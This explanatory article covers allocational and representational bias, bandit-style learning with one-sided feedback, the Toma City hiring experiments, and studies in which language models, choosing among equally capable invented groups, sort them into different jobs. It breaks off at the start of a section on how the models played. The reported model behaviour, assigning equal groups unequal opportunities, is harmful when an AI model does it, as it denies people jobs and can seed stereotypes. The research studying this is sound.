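# Allocational and representational bias in AI systems: how unequal decisions create stereotypes

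## Two kinds of harm and two sources of bias

Allocational bias (also called "allocative bias") in an AI system is an unjustified difference in how its decisions distribute jobs, loans, school places or burdens among groups of people. Representational bias is a distorted belief about, association with or depiction of a group. Most research on the two studies how representational bias leads to allocational bias. The reverse can also happen, when a system that starts with no prejudice makes a run of unequal decisions and the inequality then serves as evidence for a stereotype.

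A hiring experiment shows how that begins. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models fill vacancies in an imaginary city over forty rounds. In each round the model chose among four applicants, one from each invented group (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90 per cent chance of success in every job, but the models still sorted the groups into different kinds of work. One group might be hired as doctors, for example, and another as janitors. The groups' roles varied a good deal from run to run, so existing prejudice about the names cannot explain much of the sorting.

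### The distinction drawn in 2017

Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, developed the distinction between allocational and representational harms in 2017 with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, in *The Problem With Bias*, a paper for a conference on the history of computing. That December, Crawford presented it to a much larger audience in a keynote at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. That audience usually took "bias" to mean an estimation error or a sample that over- or underrepresents part of a population. Crawford used the word to mean a skew that harms people.

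According to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, Crawford says a harm of allocation occurs when a system grants or withholds an opportunity or resource, as when a bank's software keeps turning down women's mortgage applications. Harms of representation occur when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", as when Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas. Crawford's point was that this label did harm even though it didn't deny anyone a mortgage.

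Allocational and representational harms also develop differently over time. You can date a refused mortgage, name the applicant and compare the refusal rates for women and men. Packt Hub's *20 lessons on bias in machine learning systems*, a set of notes on the keynote, describes allocation as immediate and easy to quantify, and representation as a long-term process that affects attitudes and is hard to track. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) likewise calls harms of allocation "transactional" because they happen in discrete decisions, while harms of representation become part of a culture and its institutions, with no single transaction to examine.

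Crawford then listed five forms of representational harm. Stereotyping is the most familiar. Denigration is the use of offensive labels. A failure of recognition occurs when, for example, a camera's software wrongly detects blinking in Asian faces. An example of under-representation is an image search for "CEOs" that returned only one woman, at the very bottom. Ex-nomination, a term from cultural theory, means leaving the dominant group unnamed so that it appears to be the norm. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) correctly classifies all five as representational harms. Packt Hub's notes list them under allocative harms, which will confuse readers who first meet the distinction there.

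Later taxonomies have mostly added categories. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* and identified five kinds of harm. They kept representation and allocation, dividing allocation into lost opportunities and economic losses. They added poor quality of service for some groups (speech recognition that fails on certain accents, for example), harms between people such as harassment, and harms to society at large. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) proposes aspirational harm, for systems that narrow what people can imagine themselves becoming. These additions matter for an audit, but the original two categories are enough to examine how unequal decisions and stereotypes reinforce each other.

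### Kind of harm and source of bias

The kind of harm a system does is separate from the source of its bias, though people often confuse the two. Someone who says a system "has biased data" is making a claim about the source, not about whether anyone was refused a job or merely insulted. The abstract of Crawford's NeurIPS keynote, *The Trouble with Bias*, lists several possible causes, including the training data, the model, the system's goals and uneven performance across populations. Any of these could produce either kind of harm.

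Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, separated the kinds of harm from their sources. They kept the 2017 distinction between allocational and representational harms and identified seven sources, arranged by the stage of a machine-learning project at which each one enters. Their opening example shows that two models can both treat women worse but need different remedies. A medical researcher builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She suspects that the training records contain too few women with heart attacks, adds more, and the model improves. A colleague who is hiring lab technicians has a model that rates women as less suitable than men. He also adds more women to the data, but nothing changes. His labels were ratings that people had given to earlier candidates, and if the raters marked women down, adding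 more of their ratings only repeats the same prejudice.

For this question, the seven sources can be reduced to two, depending on whether the bias existed before the system made its first decision. Inherited bias already existed, and the system learned it from training data. Decision-produced bias arose from the pattern of the system's own decisions and their results. Either source can cause either kind of harm, which gives four combinations.

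When most people talk about biased AI, they have inherited representational bias in mind. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025) compared more than 1.5 million descriptions of imaginary workers in 41 US occupations, written by four language models, with official labour statistics. Where an occupation was already skewed towards one group, the models tended to exaggerate the skew. Across occupations, they also underrepresented white workers by an average of 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic and Asian workers.

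*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) provides an example of inherited bias that affects an allocation. It found that language models penalised disabled candidates and favoured female and Black ones, and it traced the pattern to the models' training, including the alignment stage that is meant to make a model's behaviour acceptable. Decades of experiments have found the opposite racial effect among human employers, so inherited bias can come from an attempt to correct society's prejudices as well as from the prejudices themselves.

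The hiring game provides an example of each kind of harm arising from decisions. The models' own choices led them to divide jobs among equal groups, which is the allocational case. The clearest evidence of the representational case comes from people. Wu and colleagues took the game from psychology, where human players had done the same kind of sorting, though less severely. Those players started with no opinion of groups such as the Tufa and the Weki, but after forty hires they rated some groups as warmer and more competent than others.

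| | Inherited: present before the first decision | Decision-produced: arises from the run of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Allocational** | Language models mark down disabled job candidates (*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*) | Four groups of equal ability end up in different kinds of job (Wu and colleagues) |
| **Representational** | Model-written workers exaggerate the real make-up of occupations (*Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas*) | Human players of the hiring game come to see some groups as less competent or trustworthy (Wu and colleagues) |

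Which column a bias belongs in depends on the starting point you choose. The technician-hiring model inherited its prejudice from ratings that were themselves the product of earlier decisions. Similarly, a system trained on last year's hires inherits any bias that last year's hiring produced. The division still works for a given system over a given period, which is all an experiment needs.

"Representation" here means how a system or a person depicts a group, or what they associate with it. In statistics and data science it often means a group's share of a dataset. Suresh and Guttag use "representation bias" in that sense, for a sample that includes too little of some part of the population. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures for training image software. About 45 per cent of the pictures come from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from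 India, and software trained on them does worse at recognising a bridegroom in a picture from India or Pakistan. This sampling problem is separate from how a group is depicted, since a dataset can contain plenty of women and still depict them badly, as the man hiring technicians found out. Computer scientists use the word with a third meaning when they call the numbers in which a model encodes its input its internal representations.

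### Which comes first

Representational harm is usually treated as a cause of allocational harm. According to Packt Hub's notes, Crawford places representational harm "at the root" of allocative harm. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, call representational harms "often upstream from allocational harms". *Position is Power* (2025), a study of the hidden instructions that developers give to chatbots, describes allocative harms as arising when representational problems affect who gets what. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) attributes allocational disparities only in part to representational biases in the training data. One of its examples is the finding that language models can be more likely to recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects.

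Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, turned the view into mathematics. Suppose that each member of a group has a true position p on some scale, and that observers hold in mind one stereotypical member, the exemplar, at position c. Stereotyping drags every member's apparent position towards the exemplar:

p′ = (1 − α)p + αc

The number α measures the strength of the stereotype. At α = 0 people appear as they are, and at α = 1 every member of the stereotyped group looks identical to the exemplar. The other group's positions do not change. Suppose three members of the stereotyped group have true scores of 40, 60 and 80, the exemplar is at 40, and α = 0.5. Their apparent scores are then 40, 50 and 60. An employer who hires everyone with an apparent score above 65 rejects all three, including the one whose true score is 80, but hires an equally good candidate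 from the other group.

Abbasi and colleagues worked out how stereotyped data affects two standard methods, naive Bayes classification and linear regression, and showed by experiment that it also changes the results of a third, clustering. A distorted representation can therefore produce an unequal allocation through ordinary machine learning, without further ill will from anyone. The algebra does not establish how often this happens in practice.

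The view that biased representations lead to unequal allocation has less support than its popularity suggests. Rauh and colleagues reviewed the existing benchmarks for harmful language-model output and found none that directly measured an unequal allocation of resources or opportunities. More recently, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) looked for the pattern of internal numbers by which a model encodes a job candidate's expertise. Adjusting the models' internal numbers along that pattern changed whom they hired, and the internal signals also differed among demographic groups. Yet hiring rates in this task did not differ significantly between the groups. Biased representations can affect allocation, but a measured difference in representation is poor grounds for assuming that allocation differs too.

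Bias can also start with a decision. For example, an employer's software might happen to place a Tufa in a doctor's post early on. The hire works out, and the software picks a Tufa again for the next medical vacancy. No single choice looks foolish, since a Tufa has succeeded in the job and nobody knows how a Weki would do.

But nobody will find out, because the software receives results only for the people it selects, a problem called one-sided feedback or selective labels. After a year, the records include thirty successful Tufa doctors and no Weki doctors. Evidence can also become skewed when someone looks harder in one place than another. Suresh and Guttag describe factories in which managers count workers' errors. The most closely watched site records the most errors, so managers use its apparent error rate to justify watching it even more closely, and the count rises again.

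A belief then forms from the filtered record. "Tufas make good doctors" is true as far as it goes. Nothing in the record supports the further belief that Wekis don't, but it is easy to infer from a list of thirty names with no Weki among them. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) proposed this mechanism, in which choices that are each sensible can add up to a false picture of society, for human beings before anyone tested it on language models. The belief may form in the software, in a later version that learns from the same records, or in people who walk through the hospital and notice who works there.

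Once people hold the belief, they can use it to justify the arrangement that gave rise to it. If someone asks why there are no Weki doctors, people can answer with the stereotype, which makes the pattern look natural or deserved. Social scientists call this legitimation. A manager who accepts that answer sees no reason to try a Weki in the post, and the software, which has a long record of success with Tufas, has no basis for recommending one either. The new hire is added to the same records, which then inform the next decision.

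The chain runs from a decision to filtered evidence, belief, justification and the next decision. Each link is a separate empirical claim with its own evidence, and the chain can break at any of them. For example, hiring a few Weki doctors to see how they do would correct the records, and an observer who knows how the hiring worked might not form the belief. The loop can happen under certain conditions, but it is not inevitable.

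### Objections to the distinction

If allocation and representation feed each other like this, they may not be separate kinds of harm, and many cases are hard to classify as one or the other. The best-known case, which Crawford used in the keynote, comes from *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013). Sweeney searched for 2,184 full names on two websites that carried Google's advertisements and recorded which names brought up an ad for public records with wording such as "Arrested?". First names given mainly to Black babies, such as DeShawn and Jermaine, drew an arrest ad in 81 to 86 per cent of searches on one site and 92 to 95 per cent on the other. For mainly white names such as Geoffrey and Emma, the figures were 23 to 29 per cent and 0 to 60 per cent. Dustin, a mostly white name, was an exception and drew arrest ads at least 81 per cent of the time. The ads appeared whether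 or not the company had an arrest record for anyone of that name.

Such an ad ties a group to crime, which is a representational harm. It also appears beside the search results when an employer looks up an applicant, and if the employer hires someone else because of it, the applicant has lost a job, which is an allocational harm. The source of the bias can be hard to identify. The company that placed the ads maintained that it had given Google the same wording for groups of last names, without regard to first names. That left open whether the pattern came from the advertiser or from the system that delivered the ads.

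Mixed cases are common. Shelby and colleagues assigned more than one type of harm to about 80 per cent of the articles in their review. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of software that tags photographs with descriptions, gives the example of a system that assigns people a gender based on their appearance. Such a system can demean people it labels wrongly, erase those for whom it has no tag, and expose people to job loss by making them more visible.

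Research on bias in language software often cites allocational harms but rarely measures them. For *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on the subject and recorded the harm each gave as its motive and the harm its technique addressed. Thirty papers named allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce one. By contrast, 50 papers named stereotyping as a motive and 58 offered a technique for it. In 16 per cent of the papers, the motive combined the two harms, typically by pointing to a stereotype in the software and then to a résumé filter that might one day use that software. These papers assumed that the stereotype would affect the filter's decisions, but few measured whether it did.

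Katzman and colleagues distinguished four types of representational harm: stereotyping, demeaning, erasing, and reifying, which means treating a social category as a fixed fact of nature. They sorted the methods for measuring unfairness in image tagging into five families, according to whether they look for forbidden tags, compare how often tags occur, compare accuracy, alter the picture to see what changes, or inspect the software's internals. Every family could measure every type of harm, so researchers need to state which harm they mean to measure. If they report only that a system applies the tag "doctor" less accurately to women, readers can't identify the harm from that number.

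These are good criticisms, but they apply more to careless use of the distinction than to the distinction itself. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right, which requires a way to tell them apart from allocational harms. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) accommodates the mixed cases by treating harms as effects that an output has in the world. One output can have several effects, some immediate and some later. On this account, the same words in Sweeney's ads lower a group's standing when they appear on the screen and may lose someone a job the following week.

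The distinction also matters for studying the loop. The claim that unequal decisions create stereotypes is causal, so testing it requires measuring the decisions and the stereotypes separately. The human hiring game measured both, by counting which groups got which jobs and then having players rate how warm and competent each group seemed. If a study used the job counts as its measure of stereotypes, the causal link would be true by definition.

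## How a decision-maker who sees only its own choices misjudges groups

An employer with one-sided feedback sees only how its own hires turn out. When it overestimates a group, it usually discovers and corrects the mistake, because it hires from that group and sees some of the hires fail. It rarely discovers that it has underestimated a group, because it stops hiring from that group and gets no new results that could change its opinion.

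Jerker Denrell and James March described the general problem in 2001 and called it the hot-stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. In 2005 Denrell applied the idea to impressions of other people, arguing that someone who makes a bad first impression gets fewer chances to make a better one. Le Mens and Denrell showed in 2011 that even a person who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires can form a biased impression if information about one group is always available and information about another is not.

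In each of these accounts, something favors one group over another from the start, such as a bad experience or easier access to one group. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, found that stereotypes formed even without such an imbalance. They assumed that all groups were equally good and equally available, and that the decision-maker had no prior opinion, no loyalty to any group and no lapses of memory or attention.

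### The bandit problem

Their argument uses the multi-armed bandit problem, a standard problem in statistics named after "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate, and learns from each pull only what that machine paid. The gambler can exploit, by going back to the machine that has paid best so far, or explore, by trying another in case it pays better. Exploring uses up a pull that the gambler could have spent on a machine already known to be good.

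An employer deciding which groups to hire from faces the same problem as a gambler deciding which slot machines to play, with each hire corresponding to a pull. The gambler could learn every machine's payout rate by playing them all equally often, but someone trying to make money has little use for an exact figure on a machine they don't intend to play. So earning as much as possible and forming accurate beliefs require different choices, even for someone who makes no errors.

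Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 paper on clinical trials, is a well-tested way to balance exploring against exploiting, and experiments have found that it describes people's choices fairly well. The decision-maker keeps a probability distribution over each group's possible success rates. When each result is either a success or a failure, this is a Beta distribution, which is defined by two numbers. Under Beta(1,1), every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each success adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second. The estimated success rate is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

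To make a choice, the decision-maker draws one random value from each group's distribution and picks the group with the highest draw. It then sees the result and updates only that group's distribution. A group's chance of being picked therefore equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best one.

### Four equally good groups

Suppose members of all four groups in the hiring game, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, succeed 90 per cent of the time. The employer doesn't know this and starts with a Beta(1,1) prior for each group, so every group has an estimated success rate of 0.50 and a 0.25 chance of getting the first job.

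Say a Tufa gets it and does well. The Tufa distribution becomes Beta(2,1) and the estimate rises to 0.67. The other three stay at 0.50. After n Tufa successes, no failures and no hires from elsewhere, the chance that the next hire is also a Tufa is

∫₀¹ (n + 1)xⁿ · x³ dx = (n + 1)/(n + 4)

Here (n + 1)xⁿ is the density of the Tufa draw at x, and x³ is the chance that the other three draws all fall below x. The chance of picking another Tufa is 0.40 after one success, 0.50 after two and 0.75 after eight. If the first Tufa had failed, the distribution would have become Beta(1,2), and that chance would have dropped from 0.25 to 0.10. But nine first hires in ten succeed, and each time the group that happened to go first becomes more likely than the others to be picked next.

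The estimate for Wekis stays at 0.50 as long as nobody hires one, although their true success rate is 0.90. The employer has seen no Weki fail, but it also lacks the successes that would raise its estimate. A few hires only partly close the gap. For a group with m hires and a true success rate of 0.9, the estimate averages (0.9m + 1)/(m + 2), which is 0.63 after one hire, 0.70 after two, 0.83 after ten and 0.86 after twenty. On average, the employer therefore underestimates every group, but the error is smallest for the groups it hires most.

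The high success rate is essential. In *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) worked out how Thompson sampling chooses between two identical options. If every try succeeds, and the two options have had n₁ and n₂ tries, the chance that the first option is chosen next is (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2). The option with more tries is therefore more likely to be chosen again, and every final split, from all of one to all of the other, is equally likely. If every try fails, the chance becomes (n₂ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2), which favours the option with fewer tries, and the split evens out. So an employer will try other groups if its hires keep failing, but has no reason to if they keep succeeding.

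Kalvit and Zeevi also proved that a rival method, the upper confidence bound or UCB rule, ends up dividing its choices evenly between identical options. UCB picks the option whose success rate could plausibly be highest, so uncertainty about an option counts in its favour. This limits the bandit argument, because UCB is also a respectable way to maximise reward, so good decision-making doesn't always require lopsided choices. However, Bai and colleagues found that the mathematically optimal strategy for a game of limited length also fitted their results.

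Running Thompson sampling for longer doesn't even out its choices. In *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025), 10,000 simulated runs of 10,000 choices each, between two identical options, ended with the options' shares of the choices spread across the whole range from 0 to 1. But the unequal allocation can outlast the mistaken belief that went with it. After 10,000 choices, even an option chosen only a tenth of the time has 1,000 results, which is plenty for an accurate estimate.

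### Toma City

Bai and colleagues first tested the argument in a simulation, in which 50 decision-makers chose among four groups for 40 rounds. Each group had a true success rate of 0.9. The Thompson samplers mostly chose one group, which varied from run to run, and estimated its success rate to be higher than the others'. Agents that chose at random picked each group about equally often and had more accurate estimates. In another version, one group started at Beta(10,1), as if the agent had already seen nine successes from it. By the formula above, that group has a 0.77 chance of getting the first job, and the agents settled on it faster.

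People then encountered the same four groups in an online game, "Explore Toma City". In each of 40 rounds, players picked someone to help them start a small business in an imaginary city. A helpful choice earned one point, worth a cent, and an unhelpful one earned nothing. Afterwards the players estimated how many times out of 100 each group would have earned them a point, and rated each group's warmth and competence from 1 to 5.

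The first experiment had 399 participants in eight versions of the game. In the versions that matter most here, every group had a 90 per cent success rate and players had no prior information about any of them. Fifty-five people chose their own helpers. Another 45 met helpers whom the program had picked at random, ten from each group. The choosers went to the group they ended up rating best 22 times on average, and to the others 10, 7 and 5 times. A second experiment, with 2,005 participants, produced a similar pattern of 20, 10, 8 and 6. (Both sets of published averages add up to 44, although each player had only 40 rounds, so they can't be exact.)

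The choosers also concluded that the groups differed. The table gives the average estimates out of 100; the correct answer is always 90. The researchers ranked the groups separately for each player before averaging.

| Experiment and condition | Top group | Second | Third | Bottom | Gap between top and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: players chose | 86 | 67 | 57 | 42 | 44 |
| 1: program picked at random | 93 | 88 | 83 | 76 | 17 |
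| 2: players chose | 84 | 72 | 62 | 52 | 32 |
| 2: watched another player's choices and results | 89 | 75 | 65 | 54 | 35 |
| 2: watched the choices with the results shuffled | 91 | 79 | 70 | 59 | 32 |
| 2: program picked at random | 90 | 84 | 77 | 68 | 22 |

In both experiments, the more heavily a player relied on one group, the further apart their four estimates tended to be. The correlation was about 0.6 in the first experiment and 0.4 in the second.

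The second experiment also tested whether making the choices affected the stereotypes people formed. Five hundred people watched an earlier player's choices and results in the original order, a design that psychologists call yoking. Their four estimates had an average standard deviation of 14.3, against 12.9 for the people who had chosen for themselves. The difference is small and only just significant (p = 0.037), so it is safer to conclude only that the watchers' stereotypes were at least as strong as the choosers'. The bandit model predicts equal strength because both groups see the same evidence, whereas theories of active learning suggest that the two should differ. Anyone who learns from records of someone else's unequal decisions can therefore pick up the stereotype without making such decisions themselves.

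Another 501 people watched the same choices with the results in a random order. In the original games, a failure often came just before a player dropped a group, and shuffling removed that pattern. The estimates then varied a little less, with a standard deviation of 12.8, but still much more than the 8.8 among people who had met the groups at random. Uneven exposure seems to have caused most of the extra spread, and the timing of failures some of it.

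### How ranking widens the gap

The table makes the effect look larger than it is because it ranks the groups within each player, and any four numbers that aren't all identical slope downwards when sorted from highest to lowest. The ranking was still needed because different players favoured different groups. A plain average for each group would have hidden the stereotypes, since one player's high opinion of Tufas would cancel another's low opinion.

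The random condition is a baseline for how much slope to expect. Players in it met every group ten times, and their estimates still ran from 93 down to 76 in the first experiment and from 90 down to 68 in the second. Luck can explain gaps of roughly that size. If four groups each have ten tries at a 90 per cent success rate, the highest and lowest observed rates will differ by about 18 percentage points on average.

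Compared with the random condition, choosing for oneself added 27 points to the gap in the first experiment and 10 in the second. The effect also shrank in the main statistical tests, which don't depend on the ranking because they compare the standard deviation of each player's four estimates. The choosers' estimates were more spread out by 1.14 standard deviations in the first experiment and by 0.43 in the second. The effect is real, but the second experiment gives a better idea of its size because it had about ten times as many people in each condition.

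A stereotype ordinarily means a belief that a society shares. Participants in the Toma City study instead formed hundreds of private stereotypes that differed from person to person, as Bai and colleagues acknowledged. Something else has to make these stereotypes agree, such as people passing their impressions on to each other. A single hiring system that served many employers could also do it, since one accidental preference would then apply at all of them.

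### Ignorance or a low opinion?

In the worked example, the estimate of 0.50 for Wekis is the midpoint of a flat distribution, which means the employer knows nothing about Wekis, not that it has a low opinion of them. Fifty successes and fifty failures would also give an estimate of 0.50, but that estimate would be a belief based on evidence. Under Thompson sampling, the flat distribution often produces a high draw, so the employer still tries a Weki now and then, whereas the distribution based on a hundred outcomes would almost never produce a high draw.

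A questionnaire that asks for one number per group doesn't capture this distinction. Toma City's players had to give a number for every group, however little they knew about it. On average, they gave their bottom group 42 in the first experiment and 52 in the second, which is close to what someone with no idea might answer.

Still, ignorance is probably only part of the explanation. Players met their bottom group five or six times on average. Someone who started from Beta(1,1) and saw the expected nine successes in ten over six meetings would rate the group at 80. To arrive at 52, players must have had worse luck with that group than average, given bad results extra weight, or started with stronger expectations than the model assumes. Bad luck is likely to be part of it, because players tend to leave a group after a failure and so learn nothing more about it, which is Denrell's hot stove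 effect. A person whose only Weki hire went badly has a negative belief about Wekis based on a single hire.

The next Weki applicant is less likely to get the job in either case. The difference matters more once somebody hires a few Wekis, because a Beta(1,1) belief changes quickly with new evidence and a confidently held belief may not.

### From good and bad to warm and competent

Toma City produced a ranking of groups from better to worse, but real stereotypes are more complicated. People may see one group as capable but untrustworthy and another as friendly but not very able. Psychologists have found that two dimensions, warmth and competence, account for much of this variety. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025) tried to explain where these dimensions come from by giving the groups different jobs.

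They began by having 100 people rate 24 real occupations. The researchers dropped four that were hard to place, including truck driver and fashion designer. The other 20 fell into four clusters. People saw doctors and vets as both warm and competent, lawyers and bankers as competent but cold, childcare aides and receptionists as warm but less competent, and janitors and dishwashers as neither warm nor competent.

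In the main experiment, 403 new participants played a game in which the mayor of Toma City filled 40 job openings, each with a member of one of the four groups. About half the participants recommended whom to choose, and the rest watched the mayor choose at random. Every group again had a 90 per cent chance of success in every job. Wu and colleagues later adapted this game for language models.

With 20 jobs and 40 openings, each job comes up only about twice, so nobody can learn much about Rekus as cashiers from Reku cashiers. People generalise instead. A participant who found that Rekus made good custodians would go on to recommend them as cashiers and dishwashers. The researchers modelled this as a contextual bandit, in which the decision-maker learns how each group's success depends on the features of the job. Each job gets a score of +1 or −1 for status and another for trust, and each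 group has a weight for each feature, θ₁ and θ₂. The predicted chance of success is

1/(1 + e^−(θ₁ × status + θ₂ × trust))

If a group does well as doctors (+1, +1), both weights go up. If they rise from 0 to 0.5, the predicted chance of success becomes 0.73 for vets, who have the same features as doctors, stays at 0.50 for lawyers (+1, −1), and falls to 0.27 for janitors (−1, −1). The drop for janitors reflects a weakness in the model, which codes jobs in a way that makes success as a doctor count as evidence against being a good janitor. This helps push the groups into separate types of job. Human participants did not have to reason this way, so their behaviour is better evidence than the simulations.

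In the clearest example, one participant mostly gave Aimas jobs like doctor, Tufas jobs like lawyer, Wekis jobs like childcare aide and Rekus jobs like janitor. Afterwards the participant rated Aimas as warm and competent, Tufas as competent but not warm, Wekis as warm but incompetent and Rekus as neither. The groups were imaginary, but the stereotypes matched what people already thought of these real jobs, and the participant's sequence of decisions determined which group got which stereotype.

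Most participants sorted the groups less neatly. The researchers measured sorting by entropy, which is highest when recommendations are spread evenly. With four groups and four clusters of jobs, entropy can reach 2.77, and it would be about 1.39 if each cluster went entirely to one group. According to the supplement to *Costly Exploration*, participants who made their own recommendations averaged 2.17, while those who watched the random mayor saw an average of 2.65. The choosers therefore sorted the groups substantially, but far from completely. They sorted the groups again when the researchers asked how they would place 100 new applicants from each.

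The effect on beliefs was weaker. The average distance between the groups in warmth and competence was 1.86 for choosers and 1.53 for those who watched random hiring, so about four-fifths of the distance was present without selective hiring. The remaining difference is unlikely to be chance (the supplement gives p = 0.008, which fits the confidence interval better than the article's p < 0.001). On a second pair of ratings, how economically successful the groups seemed and how interested they seemed in helping others, the difference was larger (2.64 against 1.89).

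In the study, choosing based on past success clearly led people to assign equal groups to different work. It also led them, to a lesser extent, to see the groups as different kinds of people.

### When the groups do differ

Real groups might differ in their success rates at a given job, for reasons such as unequal schooling, in which case someone who learns from experience would be learning a fact. Toma City tested this with a version in which the success rates were 10 per cent for Wekis, 30 for Aimas, 50 for Tufas and 90 for Rekus. Players mostly came to choose the Rekus, and their estimates were more accurate than when all the groups were equal, but they were still wrong about the groups they met least.

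Gaps that large are easy to detect. The supplement to *Costly Exploration* also has simulations with smaller gaps. When one group succeeded around 90 per cent of the time at one kind of job and the others around 10 per cent, the simulated agents gave at least 93 per cent of those jobs to the more successful group. When the others succeeded around 80 per cent of the time, the agents still gave nearly all of each kind of job to a single group. The supplement describes this as a significant exaggeration of a small true difference.

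In one published example, the best group for high-status, high-trust jobs had a success rate of 92 per cent, but the agents gave every one of those jobs to a group with a rate of 84 per cent. In two of the other three kinds of work, they also settled on a group that was eight or nine percentage points worse than the best. They picked the best group in only one kind. This is a single example and not an average, but it is consistent with how a bandit problem works. A group that succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time is good enough to keep, and an agent that keeps it may never find out that another group is better. An outsider who assumed that the allocation reflected ability would have been wrong about three of the four kinds of work.

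### Does a false impression last?

A newer experiment gives some reason to doubt that the stereotypes formed in the 40-round game would survive a longer one. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people draw coloured balls from two bags with identical contents. The computer made the first 16 draws, 12 from one bag and 4 from the other, which led people to associate the bag they saw more often with the more common colour. They then chose which bag to draw from for another 84 draws.

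In one experiment, with 300 people, one colour earned points and the other earned nothing. The false association faded whether the winning colour made up 75 or 25 per cent of the balls. In the other experiment, with 301 people, one colour lost points and the other lost nothing. The association faded if most draws lost points but persisted if most were safe. A 2020 study by Harris and others, which used both gains and losses, had also found a lasting bias when good results were common.

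Toma City's players could win a point or get nothing, so their game resembles the version in which the bias faded. The comparison isn't exact, since they had four options, fewer rounds and a higher success rate, and nobody had planted a false impression. The contrast between gains and losses may not be reliable either. When good results were common, people ended up thinking that the two bags differed by 4 percentage points in the gains experiment and by 7 in the losses experiment, and Vanlooy and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two. Their preferred explanation is still relevant to hiring, because many employers probably worry more about a bad hire than they hope for a brilliant one. Someone who avoids a group and has no trouble may credit the avoidance, even though there would have been no trouble anyway.

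### Employers who can see a CV

Players in Toma City knew only which group an applicant belonged to, but real employers also have exam results, references and work histories. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a job market with this kind of information. Economists use "statistical discrimination" for unequal treatment by employers who have no prejudice and are only trying to predict who will do well. Most earlier theories gave other explanations for it, such as poor prospects discouraging a group from acquiring skills. Komiyama and Noda traced it to a shortage of data that the employers themselves had caused.

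In their model, firms take turns hiring one worker each. A firm sees every candidate's characteristics, and the characteristics and performance of everyone earlier firms hired. It uses these records to predict each candidate's skill, with a separate formula for each group, because the same reference letter or exam score may mean different things for different groups. The two groups are in fact identical, so one formula would do for both, but the firms don't know that. Each firm then hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill. In bandit terms this is pure exploitation, because a firm that hires only once gains nothing from an experiment whose results would only help later firms.

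Suppose the first few minority hires happen to perform badly. The formula for the minority then gives too little weight to good characteristics, so an excellent minority candidate looks mediocre. Firms hire from the majority instead, get no new data on minority workers, and the formula stays wrong. Komiyama and Noda call the extreme case "perpetual underestimation", in which no firm hires from the group again after the initial sample. This is worse than anything Thompson sampling does, since a Thompson sampler always has some chance of returning to a neglected group.

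Information about individual candidates can correct the underestimation of a minority group, but only under certain conditions. If one candidate from each group applies for every job, the underestimation eventually ends, because at some point the majority candidate is so weak that even an undervalued minority candidate looks better. That hire adds to the minority records, which improves the formula. If many majority candidates apply for each job, at least one of them nearly always looks better than the minority candidate, so minority candidates keep being passed over. Komiyama and Noda proved this for a market with one minority candidate and more than log₂ N majority candidates per job, where N is the number of firms. In such a market, the probability that the underestimation never ends shrinks only very slowly as the market grows.

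They describe the imbalance this requires as slight, but for 1,000 hires it means at least ten majority candidates to every minority one, which many people would call large. An imbalance of this size is enough to produce the result, but a smaller one might be too. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes* needed no imbalance, but its players had no information about individuals. Judging by the two models, the danger seems greatest when a decision-maker knows little about each applicant beyond their group, or when one group is heavily outnumbered.

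*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) compares Komiyama and Noda's result with a 2019 model by Che, Kim and Zhong, in which people rely on ratings and recommendations from earlier users. In that model, too, a society can get stuck in what the survey calls a "learning trap", where it knows little about the members of a group it disfavours.

The two kinds of model differ in whether decision-makers lose anything by misjudging groups. Toma City's players lost nothing by sticking to one group, because every group was equally good, so they had no incentive to find out that they were wrong. In Komiyama and Noda's market, firms do lose, since the best candidate for a job is sometimes the minority candidate they passed over. But that loss doesn't appear in their records, which contain only the people they hired.

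## Language models that form new group biases while hiring

A language model playing the Toma City hiring game has one-sided records, like the firms in Komiyama and Noda's market. Wu and colleagues had models from six companies play the game and presented the results in July 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, in the session *Oral 3C LLM Social Impact & Interpretability*.

### How the models played

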